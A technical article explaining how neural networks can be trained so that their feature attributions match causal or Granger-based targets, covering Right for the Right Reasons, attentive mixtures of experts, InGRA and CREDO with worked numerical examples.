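# Training neural networks so that their feature attributions match a known causal or temporal ground truth

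## Attributions, causal targets and the extra loss term

A feature attribution is a score that measures how much one input of a neural network, such as a pixel, a word or a sensor reading at one moment, contributed to the network's output. Engineers mostly compute attributions after training, to inspect a finished model. A smaller group of researchers computes them during training and adds a term to the training loss that grows as the attributions depart from a target. The target may come from an expert who marked the relevant part of an X-ray, from a diagram of known causes, or from statistics on which past measurements help to predict future ones. These researchers hope that a network with the right attributions will also depend on the right inputs.

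*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) illustrates the problem with "Decoy MNIST", a version of the MNIST handwritten digits with a 4 × 4 pixel grey square in a random corner of every image. In the training images, the square's shade is 255 − 25y for the digit y, so a network can identify the digit from the shade alone. In the test images, the shade is random. A small network trained on Decoy MNIST classified 99.6% of the training images correctly but only 55% of the test images. The same architecture reached 96% test accuracy on plain MNIST, which shows that it could learn the digits themselves. Retraining the network with a penalty on attributions that fell on the squares restored test accuracy to the plain MNIST level.

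The grey square is a *spurious feature*, meaning that it predicts the outcome in the training data but does not cause it, and may stop predicting it elsewhere. Spurious features in real data are harder to spot. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) cites a pneumonia detector for chest X-rays that relied on hospital-specific markers in the images, which correlated with how common pneumonia was at each hospital. Ordinary validation tends to miss this because the validation images usually contain the same markers. The failure appears only under a *distribution shift*, a difference between the training data and the data the model is later used on.

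### Four ways to score an input

Suppose a network f takes inputs x₁, …, x_d and returns a number f(x), for instance the score of one class. The *input gradient* of feature i is the derivative

gᵢ(x) = ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ,

the rate at which the output moves when input i moves slightly and every other input stays put. One backward pass through the network delivers it for all inputs at once. It has a well-known weakness: where the function is locally flat, a feature can have a gradient near zero even though removing it would change the prediction a good deal.

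*Gradient times input*,

xᵢ · ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ,

turns the rate into something closer to a contribution. For a linear model without a constant term the contributions add up exactly to the output. For most other models they don't, and *integrated gradients* repair this. They need a baseline x′, an input that stands for "nothing there" (a black image, say), and they average the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

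IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt.

These scores always sum to f(x) − f(x′). A computer approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, gives 20 to 300 points as typical.

*Attention weights* come from inside the network. An attention layer computes a relevance score sᵢ for each input or token, converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one,

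aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ),

and passes on the weighted average of the inputs' internal representations. It is tempting to read aᵢ as an attribution, because the network has already computed it. Sarpong and Commey are wary of this. Earlier critics showed that quite different attention weights can lead to nearly the same predictions, so the output does not pin the weights down.

What a target attribution means depends on the attribution method and, for integrated gradients, on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey consider f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at (1, 1). Integrated gradients from the baseline (0, 0) give each feature ½. From the baseline (1, 0), they give 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂, since only x₂ changes along the path. The plain gradient is 1 for both features. Each result is correct by its own definition, but a training term that pulled the plain gradients towards (½, ½) would push a model that had learned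 the function correctly away from it.

### Granger causes and hidden common causes

An old method from the econometrician Clive Granger decides which inputs to a time series model matter by comparing two prediction errors. Let ε be the error when a series is predicted from all available past information, and ε₋ⱼ the error when the past of series j is left out. If ε is smaller than ε₋ⱼ, series j is a *Granger cause* of the predicted series. In *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, Chen and Wang (2026) say that series j is not a Granger cause if the expected next value is the same with and without j's history. In their running example of inflation, output growth and a short-term interest rate, past interest rates Granger-cause growth if they improve its forecast beyond what past inflation and growth already provide. Chen and Wang also warn against reading Granger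 causality as the effect of a policy intervention.

A hidden common cause shows why. Let H be the air pressure, A a barometer reading that follows the pressure one hour later, and B the strength of the wind, which follows it two hours later with some noise e:

Aₜ = Hₜ₋₁,  Bₜ = Hₜ₋₂ + eₜ.

Suppose that H varies independently from hour to hour with variance 1, that e has variance 0.25, and that nobody recorded H. The wind's own past is useless for forecasting, and the best forecast without the barometer has a mean squared error of 1.25. Adding the last barometer reading reduces the error to 0.25. The barometer is therefore a strong Granger cause of the wind, although holding its needle still would not change the weather. If the data included H, the barometer would not improve the forecast and would no longer be a Granger cause. In *Causal Discovery from Temporal Data*, Gong, Yao and colleagues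 (2023) call the missing condition causal sufficiency, which requires the data to contain every common cause of the variables in it, and list it among the assumptions that no one can test.

### Causal graphs, direct effects and total effects

A *causal graph* has an arrow from each variable to every variable that it directly affects. Behind the arrows stands a set of equations, a structural causal model, in which each variable is a function of its direct causes and some independent noise. Gong and colleagues use a linear example with three variables:

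X = N_X,  Y = aX + N_Y,  Z = bY + cX + N_Z,

where the N terms are noise. The *direct effect* of X on Z is c, the change in Z when X rises by one and Y stays fixed. The *total effect* is ab + c, because a change in X also reaches Z through Y.

The two can have opposite signs, and a medical case that Ross and colleagues take from Caruana and colleagues is probably an instance. A model of readmission risk for pneumonia patients learned that asthma goes with lower risk. Asthma in fact puts these patients in greater danger, but they had received better care, and the outcomes in the records reflected the care as well as the disease. Let X be asthma, Y the intensity of care and Z the risk, and invent some numbers: a = 1, b = −3, c = 1. The direct effect of asthma is +1 and the total effect is −2. A linear network that receives asthma but not care as an input will fit the records best with a gradient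 of −2 for asthma. One that receives both will end up with +1. So a target for the gradient has to specify which effect it contains, and the right choice depends on what else the network receives. (With b = −1 the two routes would cancel, and asthma and risk would be unrelated in the data despite the arrow between them. Methods that infer a graph from data generally have to assume that such cancellations do not happen.)

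Two kinds of target follow from all this. For a *Granger target*, one measures how much the prediction error grows when the model has to do without feature i, and usually scales the results to sum to one:

Tᵢ = (ε₋ᵢ − ε) / Σⱼ (ε₋ⱼ − ε).

The attentive mixture of experts, for instance, trains its attention weights to match a target of this kind. A *causal-graph target* gives weight only to features that cause the outcome according to a known or estimated graph. In the weather example, the Granger target puts all its weight on the barometer, while the causal-graph target gives it none.

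A Granger target has the advantage of needing only data, but for the same reason it cannot be expected to remove a spurious feature. In the Decoy MNIST training set, the shade of the grey square predicts the digit perfectly, so a model could lose the pen strokes and make hardly any more errors. A Granger target would therefore give most of the weight to the square. A causal-graph target would exclude the square, but someone would have to know that the shade does not cause the digit, or infer it under assumptions that the data cannot confirm.

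### The objective

Once there is a target, the training objective has much the same form everywhere. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, give it as a prediction loss plus a weighted loss on explanations. In the notation used here:

L = L_pred(f(x), y) + λ · D(A(f, x), T).

Here y is the correct answer, A(f, x) the attributions, T the *target attribution* and D a distance measure. The distance term is the *attribution loss*, and the *penalty weight* λ sets how much it counts relative to the prediction loss. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary training.

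For images, T is often a mask that covers the relevant region, and *From Attribution to Action* (2025) names the sum of absolute differences and binary cross-entropy as possible distances. For text, *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) normalises both the integrated gradients and the target before comparing them. That would remove the difficulty with x₁x₂ above, since the gradients (1, 1) and the target (½, ½) agree once both are scaled to sum to one. Targets can also be continuous. Dembinsky and colleagues mention that Talies and colleagues derived theirs from the stress field around a crack tip.

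For neural networks the approach goes back to Ross and colleagues. Drucker and Le Cun had penalised input gradients as early as 1992 to improve generalisation, but on all inputs alike. Ross and colleagues added a mask M, with M_nd = 1 wherever feature d should be irrelevant to example n, and penalised

λ Σₙ Σ_d (M_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)²,

where ŷₙₖ is the predicted probability of class k. The target is thus zero at the marked positions, and elsewhere there is none. They preferred shrinking irrelevant gradients to enlarging relevant ones because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant gradient should be, and far from the decision boundary it ought to be small anyway.

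Their other experiments give some idea of how much annotation this takes. On toy images that two different rules could classify equally well, the network always learned the corner-pixel rule. A penalty on the corners made it switch to the other rule, but this required masks for about 1,000 images, 5% of the data. Fifty masks were enough if every training batch included annotated images. In a tabular test, they attached measurements of iris flowers to records of breast tumours. Accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when they removed the flower columns from the test set, and the penalty closed almost all of that gap.

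λ is hard to set by the usual method, which is to try several values and keep the one with the best validation accuracy. If the validation set contains the same spurious feature as the training data, this method favours models that exploit it. Ross and colleagues instead raised λ until the prediction loss and the attribution loss had similar magnitudes, which in most of their experiments meant λ = 1,000. Being off by a factor of ten did little harm, but with much larger values the attribution loss outweighed the prediction loss and the network guessed at random.

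### One step by hand

Suppose we train the linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ to predict an outcome y that always equals x₁, and x₂ is an exact copy of x₁ in the training data. Any two weights that sum to one then predict y perfectly on that data, so they all have the same prediction loss. Suppose ordinary training stopped at w = (0.2, 0.8).

The input gradient of a linear model is just its weights. The causal-graph target is (1, 0), so the squared distance is

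(0.2 − 1)² + (0.8 − 0)² = 1.28,

and with λ = 0.5 the total loss is 0 + 0.64. The derivative of the weighted attribution loss with respect to w is 2λ(w − T) = (−0.8, 0.8). A step of size 0.25 in the opposite direction gives w = (0.4, 0.6). On the training example x = (1, 1) the output is still 1, while the squared distance has dropped to 0.72. Every further step closes a quarter of the remaining gap, and w approaches (1, 0).

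These changes to the weights don't affect the training predictions, but they do affect predictions for inputs where x₂ differs from x₁. For x = (1, 0), where the right answer is 1, the original weights give 0.2, the weights after one step give 0.4, and the final weights give 1.

A penalty on the irrelevant feature alone, λw₂², also leads to (1, 0), but less directly. The first step lowers w₂ to 0.6 without changing w₁, so the output on x = (1, 1) falls to 0.8, and reducing the new prediction error then requires raising w₁. The two losses push w₂ in opposite directions during training. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) warns that in deep networks such a conflict can drive training into a bad local optimum. The example is also easy because x₂ contains no information that x₁ lacks. If it did, removing x₂ would reduce accuracy on the training distribution.

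### Why a loss on gradients needs a second differentiation

Training changes the weights according to the derivative of the loss with respect to those weights. If the attribution is a gradient, the loss already contains a derivative with respect to the inputs, and training needs the derivative of that derivative. In the linear model this is trivial. In the smallest nonlinear network, f(x) = v · tanh(wx), the input gradient is

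v · w · (1 − tanh²(wx)),

and to update v and w one has to differentiate this whole expression again.

Standard software computes the gradient of the extra loss term automatically, by *double backpropagation*. Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, describes this as ordinary backpropagation through a network of twice the depth, made by joining the original forward and backward passes end to end. For a network of L layers, Etmann counts 2L − 1 expensive linear operations in an ordinary training step and 5L − 2 in a step with a gradient penalty, or 4L − 1 in some simpler cases. With ten layers, the penalty raises the count from 19 to 48 or 39, which is roughly two to two and a half times the work.

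A penalty on the full *Jacobian*, the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input, repeats the extra work for each output. With ten layers and ten outputs, the count rises to 309, or to 219 with a shortcut that Etmann derives for networks with piecewise linear units such as ReLUs. Ross and colleagues avoid this repetition by summing the log-probabilities over the classes before differentiating. *Layer-wise Derivative Controlled Networks* (2026) identifies extra memory use and numerical overflow in small models as further problems, and proposes computing the derivatives during the forward pass instead. Integrated gradients take even more computation because each point on the path needs its own gradient. Penalizing attention weights avoids the extra work because the forward pass already produces them, so one differentiation is enough.

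ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so their input gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the boundaries between pieces. Etmann finds that this hinders optimisation of the gradient less than one might expect, because the gradient still varies with the weights inside each piece, and averaging over a batch of examples smooths the jumps.

### What "correct" can mean

In the linear example, the gradient is the weight, so the attribution could improve only if the model did too. Deep networks don't guarantee this, and for them a "correct" attribution can mean two things. The first is that the attribution describes the model accurately, giving high scores to the inputs whose change or removal alters the output. The model's *reliance* on an input is how much the output actually changes, whatever the attribution shows. The second meaning is that the model's reliance on its inputs matches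 the world. A heat map that highlights the grey square in Decoy MNIST is correct in the first sense but shows that the model fails in the second.

Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural Network Attributions* that a strange heat map alone does not show whether the attribution method failed or the network learned something strange. They also show that, if the inputs do not cause one another, the gradient is the per-unit effect on the network's output of a tiny intervention on one input, with the others held fixed. The gradient does not establish whether the same intervention would change the outcome in the world. Nor does a spurious correlation in the data prove that a model relies on it. To test for this, *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) recommends changing the suspect feature while preserving the clinical content and checking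 whether the predictions change.

The attribution loss measures only the distance between attribution and target. It can fall because the network stops using the spurious feature, or because the attribution no longer shows that the network uses it. For example, the squares in the Decoy MNIST training set have just ten shades, 25 grey levels apart. A function that is flat around each shade and climbs steeply between them has a zero gradient on the square in every training image, so the penalty is zero, but it can still identify the digit perfectly from the square. The network of Ross and colleagues evidently did not learn such a function, but the evidence for that is its recovered accuracy on images with random shades, because the gradients could not have distinguished the two cases.

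How often this happens in real training has to be measured, and recent results are not very encouraging. Dembinsky and colleagues distinguish plausibility, an attribution's agreement with human annotations, from fidelity, the causal relevance of the highlighted features to the model's decision. In their experiments with artificial spurious features, losses on attributions raised a measure of plausibility by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised average accuracy by at most 1.6 points.

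## Attentive mixtures of experts: attention trained to match Granger-causal importance

Attention weights help compute a network's output, so they can diverge from what the network relies on less easily than attributions that play no part in the computation. In *Granger-causal Attentive Mixtures of Experts*, Schwab, Miladinović and Karlen (2018) built a network whose output is a sum of contributions, one per feature or group of features, each scaled by an attention weight. They trained these weights to match a target based on Granger-causal importance.

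### One expert per feature

A mixture of experts consists of several small networks, the experts, and a gating mechanism that sets how much each expert counts for a given input. Usually every expert receives the whole input. Schwab and colleagues divide the features among the experts instead, so that expert i receives only its own feature or group of features xᵢ. From xᵢ it computes a hidden representation hᵢ and a local prediction yᵢ. Joined end to end, the results of all n experts form one long vector:

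h_c = (h₁, y₁, …, h_n, y_n).

Each expert also has a small gating network, which turns h_c into a vector uᵢ and compares it with a learned vector vᵢ. The dot products uᵢ · vᵢ are the scores that the usual attention formula, called a softmax, turns into weights aᵢ. The output is the weighted sum of the local predictions:

uᵢ = activation(Wᵢh_c + bᵢ),

y = Σᵢ aᵢyᵢ.

The architecture alone doesn't guarantee that aᵢ is the share of the output that comes from feature i. The gates receive h_c, which carries information about every feature, so a feature can change the output by moving weight between *other* experts. Suppose expert 1 always predicts +1, expert 2 always predicts −1, and the gates give all the weight to expert 1 when feature 3 is positive and to expert 2 when it is negative. The output then depends only on feature 3, even though feature 3 has an attention weight of zero.

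Ordinary training does not penalize such solutions. The network can also collapse, with one expert receiving a weight of 1 and all the others 0. Schwab and colleagues added their second loss to prevent this and to make the weights track how useful each expert's information is.

### From prediction errors to a loss

During training, n + 1 further networks, the *auxiliary predictors*, estimate the correct answer from the experts' hidden representations. One receives all the representations, and each of the others receives all but a different expert's. On a training example, the error is ε with all the experts and ε₋ᵢ without expert i, measured as absolute error for regression and cross-entropy for classification. As in any Granger target, expert i's share Tᵢ is the drop in error from including it, ε₋ᵢ − ε, divided by the sum of the drops for all experts.

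Every training example has its own target. The attribution loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between target and attention, averaged over the examples,

D(T, a) = Σᵢ Tᵢ ln(Tᵢ / aᵢ),

and the total loss is

L = (1 − α) L_main + α L_Granger.

Dividing the objective by 1 − α gives its usual form, with a penalty weight of λ = α/(1 − α). At α = 0.5 the two losses count equally, and at α = 0.04 the attribution loss counts about one twenty-fourth as much as the prediction loss. The formula has no term for the auxiliary predictors' own errors, although those predictors are trained at the same time as the rest of the model.

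Take three experts A, B and C. With everything available the error is 0.20, and it is 0.50 without A, 0.30 without B and 0.20 without C. The drops are 0.30, 0.10 and 0, which sum to 0.40, so the targets are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. If the attention is currently 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the divergence is

0.75 ln(0.75/0.4) + 0.25 ln(0.25/0.4) + 0 ≈ 0.47 − 0.12 = 0.35.

C contributes nothing to this sum directly. Its weight of 0.2 is costly only because A could have had it.

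For a softmax, the derivative of the divergence with respect to each score is aᵢ − Tᵢ, here −0.35, 0.15 and 0.20. A gradient step of size one therefore raises A's score by 0.35 and lowers the other two. The new attention is about 0.53, 0.32 and 0.15, and the divergence falls to 0.20.

Computing the target attributions requires the correct answer, which isn't available for a new input, but the gates have learned to estimate them from the features alone. The auxiliary predictors can therefore be discarded after training, and a single forward pass gives both the prediction and the attributions.

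The method also requires less computation than *Shapley values*, which come from game theory and average a feature's contribution over all subsets of the other features. With six experts, Schwab and colleagues need seven auxiliary predictors, whereas training a separate model for every subset would take 64.

### Prescriptions, cancers and digits

One task was to forecast next month's demand for prescription items at medical practices in England, using data from 2011 and 2012. The 585 input features fell into six groups, each with its own expert: past demand, online searches, regional weather, demographics, the economy and the labour market. The test set held 9.07 million time series from 1,891 practices that were absent from the training data.

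A plain feedforward network had an error of 32.87%, measured as SMAPE, which scales each miss by the size of the actual and predicted values. The attentive mixture had an error of 33.08% without the Granger loss and 33.85% with it, at α = 0.04. But the loss raised the agreement between attention and target on the test set from r² = 0.19 to 0.84.

Schwab and colleagues also ran ARIMA, a classical forecasting method that used only past demand, and its error was 34.98%. The plain network beat ARIMA by 2.11 points and the mixture with the Granger loss beat it by 1.13, so the mixture's extra 0.98 points of error removed nearly half of the plain network's advantage. The new objective added 0.77 of those points and the architecture added the other 0.21, though the 0.21 could be noise because each figure comes from the best of 35 runs and is reported without a spread. Schwab and colleagues suspect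 that the gradients of the two losses interfere with each other.

They also varied α from 0 to 0.1 in steps of 0.01, again with 35 runs. As α increased, the Granger loss fell steeply and then levelled off, while the forecasts got slightly worse. At α ≈ 0.03, the network achieved about 80% of the possible gain in agreement and kept most of its accuracy.

The cancer experiment had the opposite result. The task was to identify which cancer a person had from gene activity measurements, using data from 801 people with breast, kidney, colon, lung or prostate cancer. Schwab and colleagues used 100 genes and gave each its own expert, a network with a single hidden neuron. Averaged over 35 runs, the error on the test set of 161 people was 1.10% (roughly two people) for a plain network, 4.86% (roughly eight) for the mixture at α = 0 and 2.16% (three or four) for the mixture at α = 0.05. The Granger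 loss more than halved the mixture's error, but the plain network's error was still the lowest.

The attention's behavior at α = 0 probably explains the difference. It had collapsed onto one gene for each type of cancer, five genes in all. To put its weight on a different gene for each type, the gating mechanism must already have told the types apart, and it had access to all 100 genes. This looks like the loophole from the example with feature 3, since the attention fell on five genes but the decision depended on more. So whether the objective appears to help or hurt depends a good deal on how badly the attention behaves without it.

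To check the attributions against outside knowledge, Schwab and colleagues took the ten genes with the highest average scores under each method and searched the medical literature for reported links to the cancer. They found links for all ten genes at α = 0.05, eight each with SHAP and LIME, seven with DeepLIFT and two at α = 0. SHAP and LIME score features by running a finished model on many altered copies of an input, while DeepLIFT passes scores backwards through the network. There are reasons to be cautious about relying on these counts.

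At α = 0, only five genes had non-zero scores, so the count could not exceed five. A random forest trained without an attribution loss also reached ten.

Neither experiment tests whether the attention matches how much the network relies on each input. A third, on handwritten digits, comes closer. Schwab and colleagues trained classifiers to tell 8s from 3s, masked the highest-scoring 10% of pixels in each of 100 images of an 8, and measured how far the log odds moved towards 3. The mixture at α = 0.1 did about as well as SHAP. They also report that mixtures with a lower Granger loss on test images found the important pixels more reliably, and they propose this loss as a measure of how far to trust the attributions. But the comparison covered only four networks, and the researchers had stopped training two of them after ten epochs to obtain higher losses. Those two may have done worse simply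 because they had learned less.

The gain in speed is beyond dispute. These are the CPU seconds that each method took to compute its attributions:

| Method | Digits | Prescriptions | Cancer genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive mixture | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| DeepLIFT | – | 24 | 6 |
| LIME | 2,063 | 10,464 | 80 |
| SHAP | 982 | 729,068 | 6,119 |

The prescription column covers only three practices, and SHAP used only five altered copies of each input there because a hundred would have taken nine months. The mixture took an average of 0.21 CPU hours to train, compared with 0.06 for the plain network. It can explain only its own predictions, whereas SHAP and LIME work on any model.

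### A target from the network's own predictors

An r² of 0.84 measures agreement with importance targets computed from the network's own auxiliary predictors. These predictors are imperfect, so the difference ε₋ᵢ − ε depends on how well two separate networks have learned as well as on what information one of them lacks. The auxiliary predictors can also combine the hidden representations freely, while the main output is always a weighted average of local predictions. A feature's target importance may therefore reflect information that the main output can use only through the gates, or not at all.

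*You Mostly Walk Alone* (Makansi, von Kügelgen et al., 2021) studies attributions for models that forecast the movements of pedestrians, vehicles and basketball players. One of its conditions for interpreting Granger's test causally is that the prediction makes full use of the available past. If a model never learned to use an influence, removing that influence does not make its predictions worse, so a score near zero does not show that the influence is absent.

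During joint training, the auxiliary predictors are differentiable, and the published equations do not specify that the target is held fixed while the attention moves towards it. If gradients also flow into the target, the network can reduce the attribution loss by changing the hidden representations until the *target* matches the attention.

Two of the same researchers, Schwab and Karlen (2019), later removed the auxiliary predictors in *CXPlain*. They start from a finished model, replace one feature at a time with zero or its average value, and record how much the model's error grows. A separate network then learns to predict the normalised results. With N examples and p features, this takes N(p + 1) runs of the model, but the target now measures how much that particular model relies on each feature to reduce its error. Schwab and Karlen add that the scores don't show whether the inputs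 cause the outcome in the real world. The finished model is unchanged, so it keeps its accuracy along with any reliance on spurious features. Someone who only wants an explanation therefore has little reason to use joint training.

### Negative drops and duplicate features

On a single example, a predictor with less information can be more accurate by luck. If the error without C in the worked example had been 0.05, the drops would have been 0.30, 0.10 and −0.15, and the targets 1.2, 0.4 and −0.6. These targets still sum to one, but they are not valid shares because one is negative and another exceeds one, and the divergence would require the logarithm of a negative number. If the drops were 0.10, 0 and −0.10, normalising them would mean dividing by their sum, which is zero.

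The equations for the attentive mixture do not prevent this. Schwab and Karlen use the same normalisation and describe the results as lying between 0 and 1, which holds only if no drop is negative. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Inductive Granger Causal Modeling for Multivariate Time Series*, replace every negative drop with zero. This keeps the targets valid as long as at least one feature helps, but biases them towards useless features. If C's drop is +0.10 on half the examples and −0.10 on the other half, C is useless on average. After clipping, its target is 0.10/0.50 = 0.2 on half the examples and 0 on the rest, an average of 0.1.

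Duplicate features distort the targets even when the auxiliary predictors are perfect. Suppose the data contain A, an exact copy A′, and B. Leaving out either A or A′ does not raise the error, because the other supplies the same information. If the error is 0.20 with all three features and 0.30 without B, the targets for A, A′ and B are 0, 0 and 1. But leaving out both copies would raise the error to 0.50, so the most useful measurement is assigned zero importance because it appears twice.

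In an attentive mixture this can damage the predictions too. If the attention matched the target exactly, the output would be B's local prediction, which can't use A because B's expert never receives it. The main loss counteracts this, and α determines how much of A's contribution remains. Shapley values avoid the problem by also counting the cases in which one copy of A is already missing. If the gains from A and B add up, each copy of A gets a share of 37.5% and B gets 25%. The method saves computation by using only one auxiliary predictor per feature, but this also prevents it from detecting the importance of duplicated features.

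Schwab and colleagues discuss the opposite case, in which two features help only when used together. Leaving out either one loses the whole gain, so both get equal credit, which seems reasonable. For duplicates, the practical remedy is to group related features, as in the prescription experiment, where all the weather variables shared an expert. The experiment with one expert per gene lacked this protection, even though genes are often active together.

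### Does exclusion measure causal strength?

Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, object to measuring the strength of a cause by leaving it out of a prediction. They distinguish between ignoring an influence and cutting it. To *ignore* X, one predicts Y as well as possible from the remaining variables, so anything correlated with X can fill in for it. To *cut* the arrow from X to Y, one keeps the mechanism that produces Y but feeds it random values of X, drawn from X's usual distribution independently of everything else. They define causal strength as the divergence between the original distribution and the one after the cut. Their objection applies to the attentive mixture, because its auxiliary predictors ignore influences without cutting them.

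Their main example has two series of zeros and ones, each of which copies the other's previous value and makes an error with probability e. The only direct cause of Yₜ is Xₜ₋₁. But Xₜ₋₁ is itself a copy of Yₜ₋₂, so Y's own past predicts Yₜ nearly as well, and fails only when exactly one of the two copies went wrong. Writing H(p) for the entropy in bits of an event with probability p, the information that X adds to Y's past is

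H(2e(1 − e)) − H(e),

while the causal strength of X is

1 − H(e).

With a copying error rate of 10%, X adds 0.21 bits of information and has a causal strength of 0.53 bits. At 1%, it adds only 0.06 bits, but its causal strength rises to 0.92 bits. As the error rate approaches zero, the added information falls to zero and the causal strength rises to one bit.

Normalisation hides this effect when there are only two series. Y's past adds nothing once Xₜ₋₁ is known, so X gets the entire target at any error rate above zero. The effect would be visible if a competing third feature always reduced the error by 0.06 bits, because X's share of the target would then fall from 78% to 50% while its causal strength increased.

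Cutting arrows one at a time can still miss the influence of duplicates. Janzing and colleagues give the example of a decoder that takes a majority vote over several copies of one bit. Cutting any single arrow changes nothing, because the other copies outvote it, so each arrow has a strength of zero although together they carry one bit. The influence appears only when several arrows are cut at once. The strength of an arrow is also not a share of credit because, as *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) points out, it does not separate the information that arose at a variable from what the variable passed on from its own causes.

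It is less clear how much the choice matters in practice. Makansi and colleagues compared the two approaches on basketball data, either removing a player or substituting a random one from another game, and reached the same conclusions about which features mattered. However, they tested only one model on one dataset, and they scored it after training, so no attribution loss was involved. The objection is strongest when features predict one another well, which is also when duplicates do the most harm.

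### InGRA: the target used directly as attention

Chu and colleagues at Alibaba built the Granger target into a system called InGRA. It handles many individuals at once, such as thousands of products, each with its own set of time series. Every series has its own recurrent encoder and local prediction, and auxiliary predictors compute the drops in error as before. InGRA then uses the clipped and normalised drops, q, directly as attention weights instead of training a gate to match them.

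For short series q is noisy, so InGRA also learns a small number of *prototypes*, attention patterns that many individuals share. It compares q with each prototype by the cosine of the angle between them, picks a similar one, r, by a nearly discrete random choice, and mixes the two:

a = m q + (1 − m) r.

Chu and colleagues write α for the mixing weight m, but it is not a penalty weight. The training loss consists of the prediction error, the errors of the auxiliary predictors and a penalty on prototypes that resemble each other. It has no term for the divergence between attention and target because the target is already part of the attention.

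This shortcut is a drawback for forecasting because computing q requires the prediction errors, which depend on the true next value that the model is supposed to forecast. The gates of the attentive mixture avoid this problem by estimating the target from the inputs. InGRA is therefore better suited to finding structure in past data, and Chu and colleagues evaluate it on that task. Their tables report how well it recovers known causes but not its forecast errors, so they don't show how the method affects forecast accuracy.

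InGRA did well at finding causes. On synthetic data with ten candidate series, three shared causal structures and only 20 time steps, it reached an average precision of 0.79 without prototypes and 0.82 with them, compared with 0.47 for an earlier recurrent network with ordinary attention. An average precision of 1 means that every true cause ranks above every other series. With 1,000 time steps, InGRA's score rose to 0.97 without prototypes and 0.998 with them. Its lead over a classical linear Granger test was much smaller with twenty candidate series, at 0.86 against 0.83. InGRA recovered every cause in simulated financial data. On brain imaging data it scored 0.64 against 0.59 for the network with ordinary attention, but scores varied across datasets by far more than that gap.

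Chu and colleagues also ran an intervention, which is rare in this literature. They trained InGRA on the records of 30,665 items from an online shop and picked 100 whose position on the page appeared, with high confidence, to Granger-cause their popularity. In August 2019 they moved a random half of these items by one place for eleven days and left the rest alone. From the fourth day on, popularity grew faster in the moved half. The experiment confirms that position affects popularity for these items, which is unsurprising. A stronger test would also have moved items for which InGRA found no such link, to see whether this affected their popularity.

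## CREDO: gradients trained to match known causal effects

The attentive mixture takes its target from the training data, so it cannot correct errors in those data, though an expert sometimes can. A lender may have to ignore an applicant's race, and a doctor may know that a drug's side effects are worst at very small and very large doses. *Matching Learned Causal Effects of Neural Networks with Domain Priors* (Kancheti, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) turns such knowledge into a target for a network's gradients. A *domain prior* is a function g(t) that describes how the outcome responds to the value t of one feature. Often the expert knows only its shape, such as flat, rising or U-shaped. The paper's method, CREDO (from "causal regularization using domain priors"), adds an attribution loss that compares the slope of g with the network's input gradient.

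### Why the slope and not the effect

It might seem simpler to compare the effects themselves. Let t be the feature in question, Z the features that t influences, W all the other features, and t* a baseline value such as a dose of zero. The average direct effect of t on the network's output is

effect(t) = E[f(t, Z, W)] − E[f(t*, Z, W)],

where E averages over the values of Z and W. Matching this to g is awkward. The expert would have to supply absolute amounts when all they know is a shape, someone would have to choose t*, and every evaluation requires an average for which there is no closed formula. Differentiating with respect to t removes the second term, and the baseline with it:

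d effect(t)/dt = E[∂f(t, Z, W)/∂t].

Any unknown constant in g disappears in the same way. What remains to be matched is an ordinary input gradient.

Kancheti and colleagues prove that a feature's direct effect on a network's output can always be computed. Hidden common causes can't confound it, because the output depends only on the network's observed inputs. Whether this effect matches the one in the real world depends on the prior. Kancheti and colleagues also assume that every value of the feature t can occur with every combination of the other features. Exact duplicates violate this assumption, since the data contain no cases where the copies differ.

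### The loss on one patient

The attribution loss is

R = (1/N) Σⱼ max(0, ‖M ⊙ ∇f(xʲ) − G′ʲ‖₁ − ε).

∇f(xʲ) is the Jacobian at training example j. The mask M has a 1 wherever the expert has a prior for that feature and output and a 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. G′ʲ contains the slopes of the priors, with zeros where there is no prior. The bars denote the sum of the absolute deviations, and ε is a tolerance below which the penalty is zero. The training objective adds λR to the prediction loss, where λ is the penalty weight.

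Suppose a network predicts the severity of side effects from a drug's dose, the patient's age and a 0/1 marker for the hospital. The expert believes severity is U-shaped in the dose, with g(t) = ½t² when t is measured from the best dose, so the slope is t. The hospital should have no effect, and there is no prior for age. For a patient with t = 2, the mask is (1, 0, 1) and the target slopes are (2, 0, 0). If the network's gradient is (1.4, 0.7, −0.3), the deviations are 0.6 for dose and 0.3 for hospital, while the mask excludes age. The deviations total 0.9, and subtracting ε = 0.2 leaves 0.7 as this patient's contribution to the sum over patients. Another patient with t = 1 and a gradient of (1.1, 2.0, −0.05) contributes nothing, because the deviations total 0.15, which is less than ε.

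With absolute values, the push towards the target stays equally strong until the total deviation is within the tolerance ε, whereas with a squared distance it weakens as the deviation shrinks. All the priors share one ε, so a network with ten priors is allowed no more total deviation than a network with one.

If the prior is "no effect", the target slope is zero and the loss becomes max(0, ‖M ⊙ ∇f‖₁ − ε), averaged over the data. This uses the same idea as the 2017 penalty that removed the grey squares' influence in Decoy MNIST. Kancheti and colleagues call the two equivalent, but the functions differ slightly. The older penalty squares the gradient of the summed log-probabilities and has no tolerance. When a two-class network gives both classes equal probability, the two log-probabilities change by equal and opposite amounts, so the older penalty is zero however sensitive the network is.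 CREDO avoids this problem because it treats each output separately.

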